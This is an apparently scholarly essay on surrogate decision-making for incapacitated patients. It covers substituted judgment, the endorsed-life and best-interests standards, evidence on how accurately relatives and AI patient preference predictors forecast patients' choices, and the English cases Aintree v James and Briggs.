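The usual defense of substituted judgment is that it extends the patient's autonomy to a time when she cannot exercise it. In *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, Broström and Johansson (2007) test this defense against the reasons for letting capable people make their own decisions. One reason is that people often enjoy running their own lives, but an unconscious patient cannot. Another is that making choices helps children learn to make them, but a patient with advanced dementia will not regain the ability because her surrogate correctly guessed what she would have chosen. Broström adds that the value of choosing freely, or of being accountable for a choice, depends on somebody actually choosing. Broström and Johansson conclude that anyone who bases the standard on autonomy must argue for doing so.

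One familiar reason for substituted judgment still seems partly sound. People usually know their own interests better than others do, so a good prediction of what a patient would choose is also evidence of what would be good for her. But on this defense the prediction is only a guide to her interests, so a surrogate could ignore it whenever the patient would probably have chosen badly.

Broström prefers to see substituted judgment as an expression of respect. A surrogate who asks what the patient would have decided acknowledges that the patient has a perspective that counts as much as the surrogate's own. Broström accepts that, on this view, a surrogate who makes an honest mistake does no moral harm merely by being wrong. This is hard to believe in Cruzan's case. Her parents wanted to free her from a condition they were sure she would have hated. If they had been mistaken, something would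 have gone badly wrong, however respectful they had been.

### Which imagined patient?

Some philosophers are puzzled by the phrase "if she were competent". A woman who has had a stroke might be competent only if she had never had the stroke, in which case she would sensibly decline treatment for it. Nagasawa (2008) is among those who object that the question leaves out the most important fact about the patient, her incompetence. The New Jersey judges had already found a practical answer by imagining Quinlan waking for a moment with her prognosis unchanged. Philosophers have offered more technical answers that compare possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have been. Johansson and Broström (2011), in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, accept that this approach may avoid the puzzle but think it misses the moral point of the standard.

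Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, identify a more serious problem. Even with the illness held fixed, the standard doesn't specify how competent the imagined patient is, or anything else about her outlook and circumstances. She might be as she was on her last capable day, or at her most capable. She might decide as she typically did, or as she would have with full information and plenty of time. *To Know or Not to Know*, an article on the early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, asks whether to follow a decision the patient made when she was clearly competent or her last one before losing capacity.

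The choice can decide the outcome. Suppose Ruth is unconscious with a blood infection. Antibiotics through a drip will probably cure her, and without them she will probably die. She has avoided needles all her life, but she has often told her brother that the fear is baseless and that she wishes she could get over it. She left no directive, and nobody asked her about the drip before she lost consciousness.

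If her brother imagines Ruth as she was last week, capable, well informed and frightened, she refuses the drip. There is a good case for this, because it is the closest he can get to the decision she would really have made, which her doctors would have had to respect if she had been awake. But if he imagines her with the same knowledge and values on a day when she was less afraid, she accepts the drip. There is a good case for this too, because it removes only her fear, which Ruth herself considered an obstacle.

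More evidence about Ruth would not help her brother choose between the two versions, since he may already know everything relevant about her. This problem is different from a relative guessing wrong. The answer also can't be checked afterwards. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a patient who recovers may not say what she would have said before she fell ill. The paper defends the idea of software that predicts patients' choices, and the designers of such software would have to decide which Ruth it should predict.

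Past experience raises a similar problem. If a patient loses capacity a week after an injury like Ms B's, the person she was that week might refuse a ventilator, but a version of her who had been through two years of rehabilitation might accept it.

Broström and Johansson argue for moderately idealized conditions, in which the imagined patient is fully informed, has thought the matter through and is free from undue pressure. Some idealization seems right, because a surrogate should not repeat a mistake about the risks just because the patient would have made it. But each idealization makes the imagined patient less like the real one, and perhaps more like the surrogate.

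### The endorsed life

Phillips and Wendler propose that surrogates choose the option that best promotes the life the patient valued for herself, including the effect she wanted to have on other people. They call this the endorsed life approach. On their view, asking what she would decide is a useful rule of thumb, because people usually choose in line with their values, but it isn't the standard itself.

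They developed it partly with a case about needles, like Ruth's. Because Ruth regretted her fear and thought it baseless, her habit of refusing injections is no reason to withhold the antibiotics. If she had avoided needles because her religion taught that they violate something sacred, her brother should decline the drip. In another example, a man loved his family, but the stress of medical decisions made him angry and he ignored their interests, always apologizing afterwards. His surrogate should take his family's interests into account, even though he would not have done so himself. A person's values also often leave several options open, so under this approach a surrogate need not search for a single correct answer, which may not exist.

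The proposal shifts the problem to working out which attitudes the patient endorsed. Ruth might have told her brother that she hated her fear, and told a friend that she would rather die than lie in a hospital bed attached to a drip. Her brother would then have to decide which of these attitudes she endorsed. The approach also lets surrogates discount what a patient did. A relative who always thought the patient's choices foolish may be quick to conclude that they never reflected her real values.

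Phillips and Wendler limit this danger by giving advance directives priority and by setting aside patients who object to the treatment now. Within those limits, their reading is better than the usual one because it relies on what Ruth valued, a fact about her life that people who knew her can give evidence about, rather than on whether she would have been frightened in an imagined hospital room, which nobody can. *Some comments on the substituted judgement standard* (2010) stays even closer to the facts by asking the surrogate to infer what the patient actually thought about such decisions, but this helps little if she had never thought about them.

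### Substituted interests

In 2010, Sulmasy and Snyder proposed a different repair, called substituted interests. As Phillips and Wendler describe it, the surrogate asks what would be best for the patient as a unique individual, instead of trying to exercise an autonomy she no longer has. Her values still matter, because what is good for a person depends partly on what she cares about. Under this standard, Ruth's brother could accept the antibiotics without claiming she would have agreed to them.

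The two proposals will often recommend the same treatment, but Phillips and Wendler illustrate the difference with a Jehovah's Witness who wanted a life without blood products. On the endorsed life approach, he receives no blood. On the substituted interests approach, his surrogate weighs the harm of violating his beliefs against the years of life he would gain, and might accept a transfusion if he is young but refuse it if he is old. Under this approach, even an advance directive is evidence about his interests rather than a binding decision.

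Applying substituted interests to a patient who has left a clear refusal goes too far. Malette's card would not have been binding, and her doctor could have defended himself by citing her age and good prospects. But for a patient like Saikewicz, who never had a view of his own that others could follow, substituted interests works much better than guessing what he would have chosen if he had been competent.

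### Leeway that the patient grants

Some people don't want even their clear instructions followed strictly. In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, Sehgal and colleagues (1992) asked 150 dialysis patients who were still able to decide whether they would want to continue or stop dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway the doctor and surrogate should have to override that wish if doing so would be in the patient's best interests. Thirty-nine percent of the patients would give no leeway, 19 percent a little, 11 percent a lot and 31 percent complete leeway.

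A patient may have good reasons to give her son leeway in following her instructions. She may trust his judgment more than her own forecast of an illness she has never had. Or she may prefer to stay on a ventilator longer than she would otherwise choose, so that he does not feel he killed her. When he departs from her instructions with her permission, he is still carrying out her decision.

A son who only assumes he has leeway can't say this. He might reason that 61 percent of the patients in the survey allowed at least some departure from their wishes, so his mother probably would too. If every surrogate reasoned this way, they would take from the other 39 percent the control those patients wanted to keep, and they would exceed the permission of patients who had granted only a little leeway. The son's belief about his mother's permission is itself a prediction, and he would be using it to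 set aside something she said.

American law leaves room for the same distinction. In Cruzan's case the U.S. Supreme Court said that states need not defer to a loving family, but it left open whether they must defer to someone the patient had chosen to decide for her. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who voted with the majority, thought the Constitution might well require them to. She noted that few people leave explicit instructions, and that naming a person to decide is equally good evidence of what a patient wants. A patient who names someone while she is still capable of deciding can also say how far that person may depart from her wishes.

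## How accurately relatives and machines predict a patient's choice

A patient who names her son to decide for her usually expects him to know what she would want. Researchers test whether he does by questioning them separately. The patient, who can still make her own decisions, reads about a hypothetical illness and says whether she would want a particular treatment. Her son reads the same description and predicts her answer.

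### How often surrogates are right

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of this kind, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted 68 percent of the patients' answers correctly. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy.

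*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. That is too harsh if chance means a coin toss, which gets a yes-or-no answer right half the time. But a stranger who always gave the most common answer would be harder to beat. If two-thirds of patients want a treatment, the stranger is right about 67 percent of the time without knowing anything about the individual patients, and a son who is right 68 percent of the time is barely more accurate.

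The patients' answers are also an imperfect standard. The patients were imagining future illnesses, and the same article cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. A son may therefore understand his mother well and still fail to predict the answer she gave that day. Imagined scenarios also can't show how surrogates perform in a hospital, where they can question the doctors but are often frightened and tired.

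Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, tested whether a written directive helps surrogates predict a patient's choices. Their randomized trial included 401 older outpatients and their chosen surrogates. Some surrogates predicted the patient's choices unaided. Others first read a directive that the patient had filled in, and some of these also discussed it with the patient. None of the groups who saw a directive predicted significantly better than the unaided group, although discussion made some pairs feel that the surrogate understood the patient better.

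This result doesn't count against using directives as instructions. A woman who has refused dialysis in writing has made that decision, whether or not reading her directive helps her daughter predict if she would want antibiotics.

Surrogates may misjudge what a patient would choose partly because they consult their own wishes. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes an October 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open*, in which nearly 6,000 people read about an unconscious 85-year-old with a sudden, severe illness. Each person considered the patient both with and without dementia. They thought the surrogate should choose life-sustaining treatment in 39.8 percent of the cases without dementia and 21.5 percent of the cases with it. People who would want such treatment themselves were more likely to recommend it. An earlier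 paper from the same project, *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?* by Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, found that respondents leaned towards their own preferences when the patient's wishes were unclear.

A surrogate with no better evidence of a patient's wishes may reasonably start from what she would want herself, since relatives often share values. But this method fails when the patient disagrees with her family, which is when she most needs a surrogate to notice the difference.

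More worryingly, respondents in the 2026 study were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend life-sustaining treatment if the patient had dementia, even when the patient had left a directive asking for it. They knew from the description what the patient had asked for, so they cannot have been mispredicting the patient's wishes. The descriptions did not give the chance of survival, and some respondents may have assumed it was worse for the patient with dementia. Others may have put their own view of life with dementia ahead of the patient's request. They were also judging strangers on paper, and might have followed a parent's wishes more closely.

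### Predicting from similar people

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical tool, the Patient Preference Predictor, or P3. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, trace the idea to 2007 and explain how the tool would work. Researchers would survey many people about their background, health, attitudes and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then find which characteristics go with which preferences. If 70 percent of people who share a patient's age, sex, education and religion would refuse dialysis after a severe stroke, the P3 would estimate a 70 percent chance that she would refuse it too.

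Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built the first machine-learning proof of concept for predicting patients' preferences, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. They compared three models. The first used only demographic facts, the second used the kind of information that hospitals keep in electronic records, and the third also used richer information about the person's preferences.

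All three models predicted the participants' answers better than the participants' partners did. The best model's accuracy was 70.6 percent. To calculate this, the researchers divided the participants into five groups, trained the model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated the process until they had tested it on every group.

The comparison with partners is fair because the partners and the models answered the same question about the same people. The 70.6 percent is harder to compare with the 68 percent for surrogates in general, because the 68 percent covers many treatments, and choices about some treatments are easier to predict than choices about others.

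The models should also have to do better than predicting the most common answer for everyone. *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences to be resuscitated* used Swiss data from the same European survey and reports that 65.2 percent of respondents wanted CPR. If the proportion was similar in Starke's sample, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right about 65 percent of the time. The best model, at 70.6 percent, would have improved on that by only about five people in every hundred.

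A model can correctly predict a person's answer even when that answer rests on a mistake. Only 9.3 percent of the Swiss respondents correctly judged how likely a 70-year-old is to survive CPR given outside a hospital, and those who overestimated the chances were more likely to want it. Swissinfo's *Swiss overestimate survival chances after resuscitation* describes another Swiss study, in which 80 percent of respondents wanted CPR. One of the researchers thought that many of them would probably decide against it if they knew the real odds. If surrogates should imagine a well-informed patient, as Broström and Johansson argue, developers should train their models on answers from people who have first seen the survival figures.

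### Predicting from the patient's own words

The P3 would give the same answer for any two patients who match on the characteristics it uses. Earp and colleagues proposed a more individual tool, the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor or P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). Developers would fine-tune a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, by training it further on material from one person, such as emails, medical records and earlier treatment decisions. Doctors and relatives could then ask the resulting "digital psychological twin" what the patient would want.

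By April 2026 the group had not completed a detailed prototype, so the case for a P4 still depended largely on results from outside medicine. The most striking result comes from researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who built simulations of 1,052 real people. Each person gave a two-hour interview about their life and opinions, and a language model used the interview to answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Earp and colleagues report that the simulations scored about 85 percent.

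The 85 percent is the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' consistency when they answered the same questions again two weeks later. Because people do not always repeat their own answers, the simulations got fewer than 85 percent of the answers right. If participants repeated 80 percent of their answers, for example, a simulation that matched 68 percent would score 85 percent, because 0.68/0.80 = 0.85.

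Earp and colleagues explain this correctly, but then write that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most human surrogates achieve. The 85 percent is adjusted for how often people repeat their own answers, and the surrogates' 68 percent is not. If patients also repeated only 80 percent of their answers, the same adjustment would raise the surrogates' score to 85 percent. We can't tell from these two figures whether the simulations are better than relatives. They may be, since many survey questions offer more than two answers and are harder to guess.

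Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that the Stanford simulations did not work as a P4 would. The researchers included the whole interview in the model's instructions each time it answered, whereas a P4 would be fine-tuned on the patient's writing. Marchegiani thinks fine-tuning would almost certainly be less accurate, and that years of emails would be too long to include in the instructions. Software could get around the length problem by first searching for the relevant passages. Still, success with a careful two-hour interview is weak evidence that a model trained on whatever a patient happened to write would also succeed.

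*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reported less favorable results when it tested whether language models could learn how individual people make moral choices about allocating kidneys. Seeing 20 of a person's choices hardly improved the models' predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples was right about 82 percent of the time, or 76 percent when people could also be indecisive. So the examples contained enough information to predict individuals' choices, but the language models failed to use it. This counts against showing a chatbot a few of a patient's decisions, though not against training a predictor on them.

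Studies of treatment choices have so far revealed more about typical patients than about individuals. In *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues estimate that language models such as GPT-4 are about 70 percent accurate for average patient choices, but consider it unclear whether they can predict individual choices when patients differ. The fact that most patients prefer longer survival to lower costs isn't enough for a model to identify those who don't. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients generated from real cancer patients' answers. Synthetic patients are probably easier to predict than real ones, because their choices follow the statistical pattern that produced them. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer models may do better at all of these tasks.

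### Why average accuracy is not enough

In the Swiss study, 80 percent of people wanted CPR. If the same is true of 1,000 patients who can no longer say what they want, doctors who give all of them CPR will be right 80 percent of the time without knowing anything about any individual, but wrong about all 200 who would have refused.

A good predictor could spare some of those 200 patients, but it would also lead doctors to withhold treatment from some people who wanted it. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The reasoning behind the "clear and convincing" standard in Cruzan's case applies here too. Suppose wrongly withholding CPR is nine times as bad as wrongly giving it, and count the harm of wrongly giving it as 1. If a patient would refuse with probability *p*, treating her has an expected harm of *p*, and withholding treatment has an expected harm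 of 9(1 − *p*). Withholding is better only if 9(1 − *p*) is less than *p*, that is, if *p* is greater than 9/(9 + 1), or 90 percent.

A predictor's average accuracy does not show whether its predictions about particular patients meet this threshold. Imagine two predictors that are each correct for 850 of the 1,000 patients. Predictor A predicts that 210 patients would refuse, and is correct for 130 of them. Predictor B predicts that only 52 would refuse, and is correct for 51 of them.

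| Rule | Accuracy | Treated but would have refused | Not treated but wanted it | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 80% | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Follow predictor A | 85% | 70 | 80 | 70 + (9 × 80) = 790 |
| Follow predictor B | 85% | 149 | 1 | 149 + (9 × 1) = 158 |

Predictor A is more accurate than treating everyone, but following it does almost four times as much harm. Only 62 percent of its predicted refusals are correct, which is far below the threshold. Predictor B misses three-quarters of the patients who would refuse, but 98 percent of its predicted refusals are correct, so following it does some good.

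Developers would therefore have to report more than a single overall figure. Doctors need a probability for each patient and evidence that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 95 percent of patients with a predicted refusal probability of 95 percent would refuse. Such evidence is hard to collect because few patients get such extreme predictions. If 46 of 50 patients with predictions above 90 percent refused, the observed rate would be 92 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81 to 97 percent.

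The ratio of nine to one is a value judgment, and patients would disagree about it. Someone who dreads being kept alive by machines may think the two mistakes are equally bad, and that would lower the threshold to 50 percent. A patient who still has capacity could state her own ratio in advance, as some dialysis patients told researchers how much leeway they would allow.

If the reason for relying on relatives is that they predict well, they have to meet the same threshold. A son who predicts 68 percent of his mother's choices correctly may still be right nearly every time he feels certain, but his overall accuracy does not show whether he is. Shalowitz and colleagues concluded that predictive accuracy cannot justify relying on surrogates, and they asked whether families benefit patients in some other way. If a patient chooses her son because she wants him to decide, her reason does not depend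 on how well he predicts.

### Predictions, reasons and decisions

Many critics think that even a very accurate predictor would fail to respect the patient. The P3 does not take a patient's reasons into account, so two women of the same age, religion and education may get the same prediction even though one wants to live to see a grandchild born and the other feels that her life is complete.

The P4 was meant to answer this objection, but Georg Starke, who later led the work on the Swiss prototype, and a colleague argued that a language model could not understand a patient's reasoning either. In a 2026 reply to their critics, co-written with Rid and Wendler, Earp and colleagues say that understanding may not be necessary. A family that knows under what conditions a grandfather would refuse treatment can respect his wishes without knowing why. They add that a P4 could offer reasons for people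 to check, such as a 1990 email in which the patient told a friend about his father's stroke and wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in such a state.

The example supports Marchegiani's case more than theirs. She argues that if a patient's files contain a clear statement like John's, the family should read it and does not need the P4. If the files contain nothing relevant, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training data and presents the result in the patient's own style. For instance, it might have learned a correlation between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support. The P4 would then work like a P3, but it would be more misleading because its predictions would appear to be based on the patient's own views.

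Marchegiani instead proposes a "Patient Preference Retriever". This software would search the patient's files for relevant passages and quote them with their date, source and context, sorted into those for and against the treatment. A son could then see that a remark about "pulling the plug" was a joke from fifteen years ago, a detail that fine-tuning loses.

Marchegiani's dilemma leaves out the many patients whose files contain plenty of weak evidence but no clear statement. The daughter of the woman with failing kidneys knew that her mother hated hospitals and had turned down a pacemaker. Neither fact settles whether her mother would refuse dialysis, but together they make it more likely. A model might combine such clues better than a tired relative. Marchegiani could object that the model relies on what people with similar histories tend to choose, but so does the daughter when she assumes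 that people who hate hospitals would dislike dialysis. Retrieval still seems the better place to start, because the family can judge the evidence themselves before seeing a prediction.

Funer and Hempeler raise a deeper objection. Following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, they argue that an advance directive is itself a choice, whereas a prediction is only evidence of what someone would choose. Even a P4 that matched every directive ever written would not have decided anything on a patient's behalf. Earp and colleagues accept that a patient's explicit decisions take priority over predictions. The objection therefore allows predictors to be used where the patient has made no decision, but not to argue that a valid refusal no longer counts.

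### Checking a prediction

If doctors withhold CPR because a predictor indicates that the patient would refuse it, she dies and nobody can ask her whether the prediction was right. Earp and colleagues reply that every other method has the same problem, including asking her family. They suggest testing predictors on people with decision-making capacity, using imagined scenarios, as researchers already do with surrogates. Where possible, researchers could also use older data to predict the choices of patients who are about to lose capacity, then compare the predictions with what the patients say shortly before losing it, and again if they recover.

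This is a reasonable way to test whether a predictor does better than a relative. It is less useful for deciding whether a prediction is reliable enough to act on, because that depends on the few patients with extreme predictions and on how well imagined choices match real ones.

Earp and colleagues have also made checking harder by changing what a P4 should predict. They now agree with a critic that it should identify the treatment that best fits the patient's values, even if she would have chosen otherwise out of irrational fear or weakness of will. This is close to Phillips and Wendler's endorsed life approach, and it would allow doctors to give the antibiotics to Ruth, who hated her own fear of needles. But accuracy tests measure how often a predictor matches what people say they would choose. If Ruth refused the drip in such a test, a P4 that correctly discounted her fear would be scored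 as wrong. Developers would need another way to show that the model had identified her values and not replaced them with more sensible ones.

A language model's answer can also change with the wording of the question. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin points out that even the politeness of a prompt can have a substantial effect. Earp and colleagues reply that people are sensitive to wording too, and that developers can test many versions of a question and combine the results. Until developers do this, a doctor who dislikes an answer could reword the question and ask again.

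### Distorted data

The fear that predictors will repeat existing biases recurs in the literature that Refolo and colleagues reviewed. Do-not-resuscitate orders, which tell hospital staff not to attempt CPR, show how this could happen. Suppose doctors write these orders more readily for disabled patients than for others with the same wishes. A model trained on the orders would underestimate how often disabled patients want CPR. Doctors who trusted it would write still more orders for them, and these would become training data for the next model. The 2026 study of surrogates gives some reason to worry, since its respondents gave less weight to a request for treatment when the patient had dementia.

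Starke and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people directly what they wanted. Using hospital records to establish facts about a patient's health is less dangerous than using them to infer her preferences. But even a predictor trained on patients' own answers can be unfair if its training data include few people from some groups. If it predicts correctly for 72 percent of the majority but only 55 percent of a minority that makes up a tenth of patients, its overall accuracy is still about 70 percent. Developers should therefore publish results for each group.

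A P4 could also learn from data that misrepresent the individual. Several critics object to using social media posts, because people post what they want others to see. Earp and colleagues reply that some people express themselves more honestly online, and that people also adjust what they say to their audience when they discuss future care. A patient talking in front of her family may stress her religious faith and say little about her wish for independence. This is a fair reason not to treat any single source as the real person. Earp and colleagues would prefer that patients decide in advance which of their data a P4 may use, and they suggest interviews and questionnaires as alternatives to social media.

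### Using a prediction in a hospital

The accuracy a predictor needs depends on how doctors and relatives use it. Rid and Wendler envisaged three roles for the P3. It could inform a discussion between doctors and surrogates, set a weak default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or set a strong default that applies unless there are compelling reasons to think it conflicts with the patient's values. Others have gone further and suggested giving an algorithm the authority to decide for patients who have no legal surrogate.

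The bioethicist Nikola Biller-Andorno and her colleagues argue that a predictor should be shown to be better than surrogates before anyone uses it to challenge them. Earp and colleagues agree that this would make the strongest case for a P4, but see advantages even in one that only matches surrogates. It could be faster, could draw on more recent information than a relative has, and might relieve a daughter who feels that her mother's death depends on her alone. The argument is most convincing for patients who have nobody to speak for them, because strangers would otherwise decide. A prediction could at least inform the strangers' view of the patient's best interests.

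For patients with families, Earp and colleagues want people to remain responsible for the decision. They would let relatives choose whether to see the prediction, unless the patient is known to have wanted it used. This protects families from having to dispute a machine's prediction. It also weakens another benefit they claim, that disagreement with the P4 could reveal when relatives are following their own interests, because relatives who are doing so could decline to see the prediction.

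According to Refolo and colleagues, 78.9 percent of the 1,169 people in one survey would want a predictor used if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2 percent were against it. In a smaller study, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, though participants also worried that hospitals might use predictors to limit expensive treatment. As with leeway, the majority's support cannot count as permission from a patient who would have been in the minority.

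Yet Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) report in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no hospital had adopted a predictor by October 2025. They blame the predictors' design more than the ethics or the technology. In their view, developers have been building electronic copies of advance directives, which give a few general preferences and don't account for how fast a decision must be made or who is making it. A doctor using Starke's prototype, for example, might learn that a patient would probably accept CPR but still not know whether the patient would want weeks on a ventilator afterwards. Ferrario and colleagues recommend designing for a particular setting, such as intensive care after a severe brain injury, where doctors must make urgent decisions.

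### Recording choices early

Funer and Hempeler would put at least as much effort into helping people record their own choices as into predicting them. They report that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital are unable to make key treatment decisions, and that many people have never completed a directive or discussed their future care. Another critic compares the P4 to a needlessly elaborate substitute for a simple hammer, arguing that if developers must gather a great deal of personal information to predict what someone would choose, they might as well ask that person.

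Earp and colleagues reply that doctors and governments have promoted advance directives for decades with little success. They cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead affects end-of-life decisions or makes patients more likely to get the care they wanted. Funer and Hempeler concede that the record is mixed. They blame low uptake, shallow discussions and poor timing, and think better digital tools could help with all three.

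The reply works best for a P4 that learns from data people have already produced, because they only have to give permission. It works less well for another version that Earp and colleagues suggest, which would learn from a long interview about medical values. Someone willing to do that interview could also complete a directive, and people who avoid directives may well avoid the interview too.

The two sides nearly agree on one use of a P4, drafting an advance directive while the patient can still correct it. The model might predict that she would refuse a feeding tube if she had advanced dementia. She could then confirm, change or delete this, so her doctors would later follow her decision rather than the model's guess. Her corrections would also show where the model was wrong, which is otherwise impossible to check. The main danger is that she might sign whatever the software has written,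 as people often do with long forms. A doctor could guard against this by asking her to explain the most serious choices in her own words before she sees the model's suggestions.

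## Best interests

If a patient has left no sign of her wishes, neither a relative nor a computer has any basis for predicting what she would choose. In England, even a very good prediction does not settle what doctors should do. The standard in both situations is the patient's best interests, which people understand in two ways.

Some people treat best interests as an outside judgment of welfare. They estimate how much life, pain, pleasure and recovery each option offers, and would give the same answer for any two patients in the same condition. Others start from the patient's own wishes, feelings and values, because what is good for someone depends partly on what she cares about. The two approaches usually lead to the same decision, but they can differ when a patient's values favor something that an outsider would think bad for her, such as an earlier death.

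The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* seem closer to the outside judgment. They describe best interests as "an objective test" and give none of the Act's listed factors priority. Yet Lady Hale said in the leading case that the purpose of the test is "to consider matters from the patient's point of view". Both statements can be true if "objective" means only that a sincere decision-maker can still be wrong, since people can be wrong about what mattered to a patient.

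### The section 4 checklist

Section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* tells anyone deciding for a person without capacity to consider all the relevant circumstances, and in particular to:

- consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and when, in case the decision can wait;
- encourage the person to take part in the decision as fully as practicable;
- consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would probably influence the decision, and anything else the person would be likely to take into account;
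- consult, where practicable and appropriate, anyone the person has named, carers and others interested in the person's welfare, and any attorney or court-appointed deputy.

A woman with dementia who cannot weigh the risks of an operation may still be able to tell her doctors that hospitals terrify her. The section specifically mentions written statements that patients made while they had capacity. Under it, relatives give their views on what would be best, but above all on the patient's wishes and values.

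The section also forbids making the decision merely on the basis of a person's age or appearance, or a condition that might prompt unjustified assumptions. The official notes give the example of assuming that a physically disabled patient must have a poor quality of life and so should not receive treatment. When the decision is about life-sustaining treatment, the decision-maker must not be motivated by a desire to bring about the patient's death.

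Two people could follow every step and still disagree, because the Act doesn't specify how much weight to give each consideration. Judges have had to work that out.

### Aintree v James

Mr James, who was 68, went into the hospital in May 2012 and developed an infection that led to months on a ventilator in intensive care. He also had a stroke and further infections. After July his neurological state worsened so much that his doctors considered him unable to decide on his treatment, but he seemed to recognize his family and friends and enjoy their visits. In September the hospital asked the Court of Protection to declare that CPR and other harsh treatments would not be in his best interests if he got worse. His family thought he enjoyed his life and would want it to continue.

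Official guidance allowed doctors to withhold life-sustaining treatment that was futile, was too burdensome or offered "no prospect of recovery". The trial judge refused the declarations, taking recovery to mean a return to a quality of life that James would think worthwhile. The Court of Appeal thought recovery meant health good enough to avert imminent death. It also suggested judging James's wishes by what a reasonable patient would think. It granted the declarations on December 21, when James was much sicker, and he died ten days later.

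In the UK Supreme Court's *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), Lady Hale, writing for all five judges, preferred the trial judge's approach. A treatment can benefit a patient without curing anything, and the life it restores need only be one that he would find worthwhile. What matters is his own wishes and values rather than those of a reasonable patient. For example, she wrote that it cannot be good for a patient to serve him food he dislikes if equally nutritious food is available.

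Hale nevertheless agreed with the Court of Appeal's result, because James had deteriorated so much by the time it ruled. "We cannot always have what we want," she wrote, pointing out that even a capable patient's wishes do not always prevail. The evidence of his wishes was also limited. The lawyers could agree only that he would probably want treatment until it became hopeless.

In a 2013 note on the case, the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers thought the emphasis on the patient's own views important because earlier judges had not always shared it. But the judges in James's case did not have to decide what happens when a patient's wishes conflict with the law's strong presumption that staying alive is in a person's interests, because his family believed he wanted to live.

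### Paul Briggs

On July 3, 2015, Paul Briggs suffered severe brain damage in a motorcycle accident on his way to work. Seventeen months later he was in a minimally conscious state, with limited awareness and no way to communicate his wishes, and a feeding tube was keeping him alive. His doctors wanted to send him to a rehabilitation unit for six months. His wife, Lindsey, and the rest of his family wanted the feeding to stop so that he could die in a hospice.

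Lawyers on both sides agreed on the best realistic outcome for him. He would be happy and could choose the color of his T-shirt, though he could not work out that he needed a jumper because it was cold outside. He would feel some pleasure and some pain. He would depend on others for all his physical care, but would probably not be depressed, because he would not understand what he had lost. Patients with such severe injuries live for nine or ten years on average.

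In December 2016 Mr Justice Charles ruled in *Briggs v The Walton Centre NHS Trust & Another* that continued tube feeding was not in Briggs's best interests. He accepted that Briggs's life had value and that the presumption in favor of preserving it was very strong. But after hearing from Briggs's family and a colleague, he had no reasonable doubt that Briggs would have refused tube feeding, and he gave this more weight than anything else. Kitzinger, Kitzinger and Cowley, in *When 'Sanctity of Life' and 'Self-Determination' Clash*, call the judgment a landmark.

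Charles thought a court need not always make the choice a patient would probably have made. If a man has a history of ruinous investments, for example, the court need not make another one for him. Charles viewed decisions about life-sustaining treatment differently because they are so personal and a capable patient may make them for any reason. He wrote that the patient's wish should generally prevail over the presumption in favor of life if a court can establish that wish "with sufficient certainty". He did not say how certain a court must be, but he wanted a compelling case based on close analysis of the evidence.

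The hospital's lawyers argued that Briggs could have signed an advance refusal, and that his not doing so suggested he wanted treatment. Charles thought this unrealistic, since most people never put such wishes in writing.

A more serious difficulty was that Briggs had never considered this exact condition. In an earlier case about a minimally conscious woman known as M, Mr Justice Baker gave little weight to her remarks about not wanting to depend on others, because she had never discussed being minimally conscious and nobody could know how she felt after eight years in that state. Charles replied that nobody can ever know this about a patient who cannot communicate. In his view, evidence of a patient's wishes is weaker if the patient did not consider everything relevant, but a judge should still ask what it shows.

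Briggs's likely contentment is the hardest point to answer. Charles said it showed that Briggs's life would have value, but not that he would choose it if he could decide, because the brain damage that would make him content would also stop him from comparing his life with the one he had lost. A critic could reply that the contented man would be the one living those years and would not complain about them. Charles pointed out that the Act already lets people refuse treatment in advance for a time when they may have changed greatly. That is a good answer about English law, but it does not show that the law is right. Briggs had expressed no wish since the accident, so Charles did not have to choose between an old wish and a new one.

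An American surrogate applying substituted judgment would have reached the same decision. The two standards would give different results if the evidence were weaker. Suppose a judge thought it 60 percent likely that a patient would refuse a feeding tube. A surrogate who only had to guess her most likely choice would refuse it, but under Charles's approach the presumption in favor of life would probably prevail.

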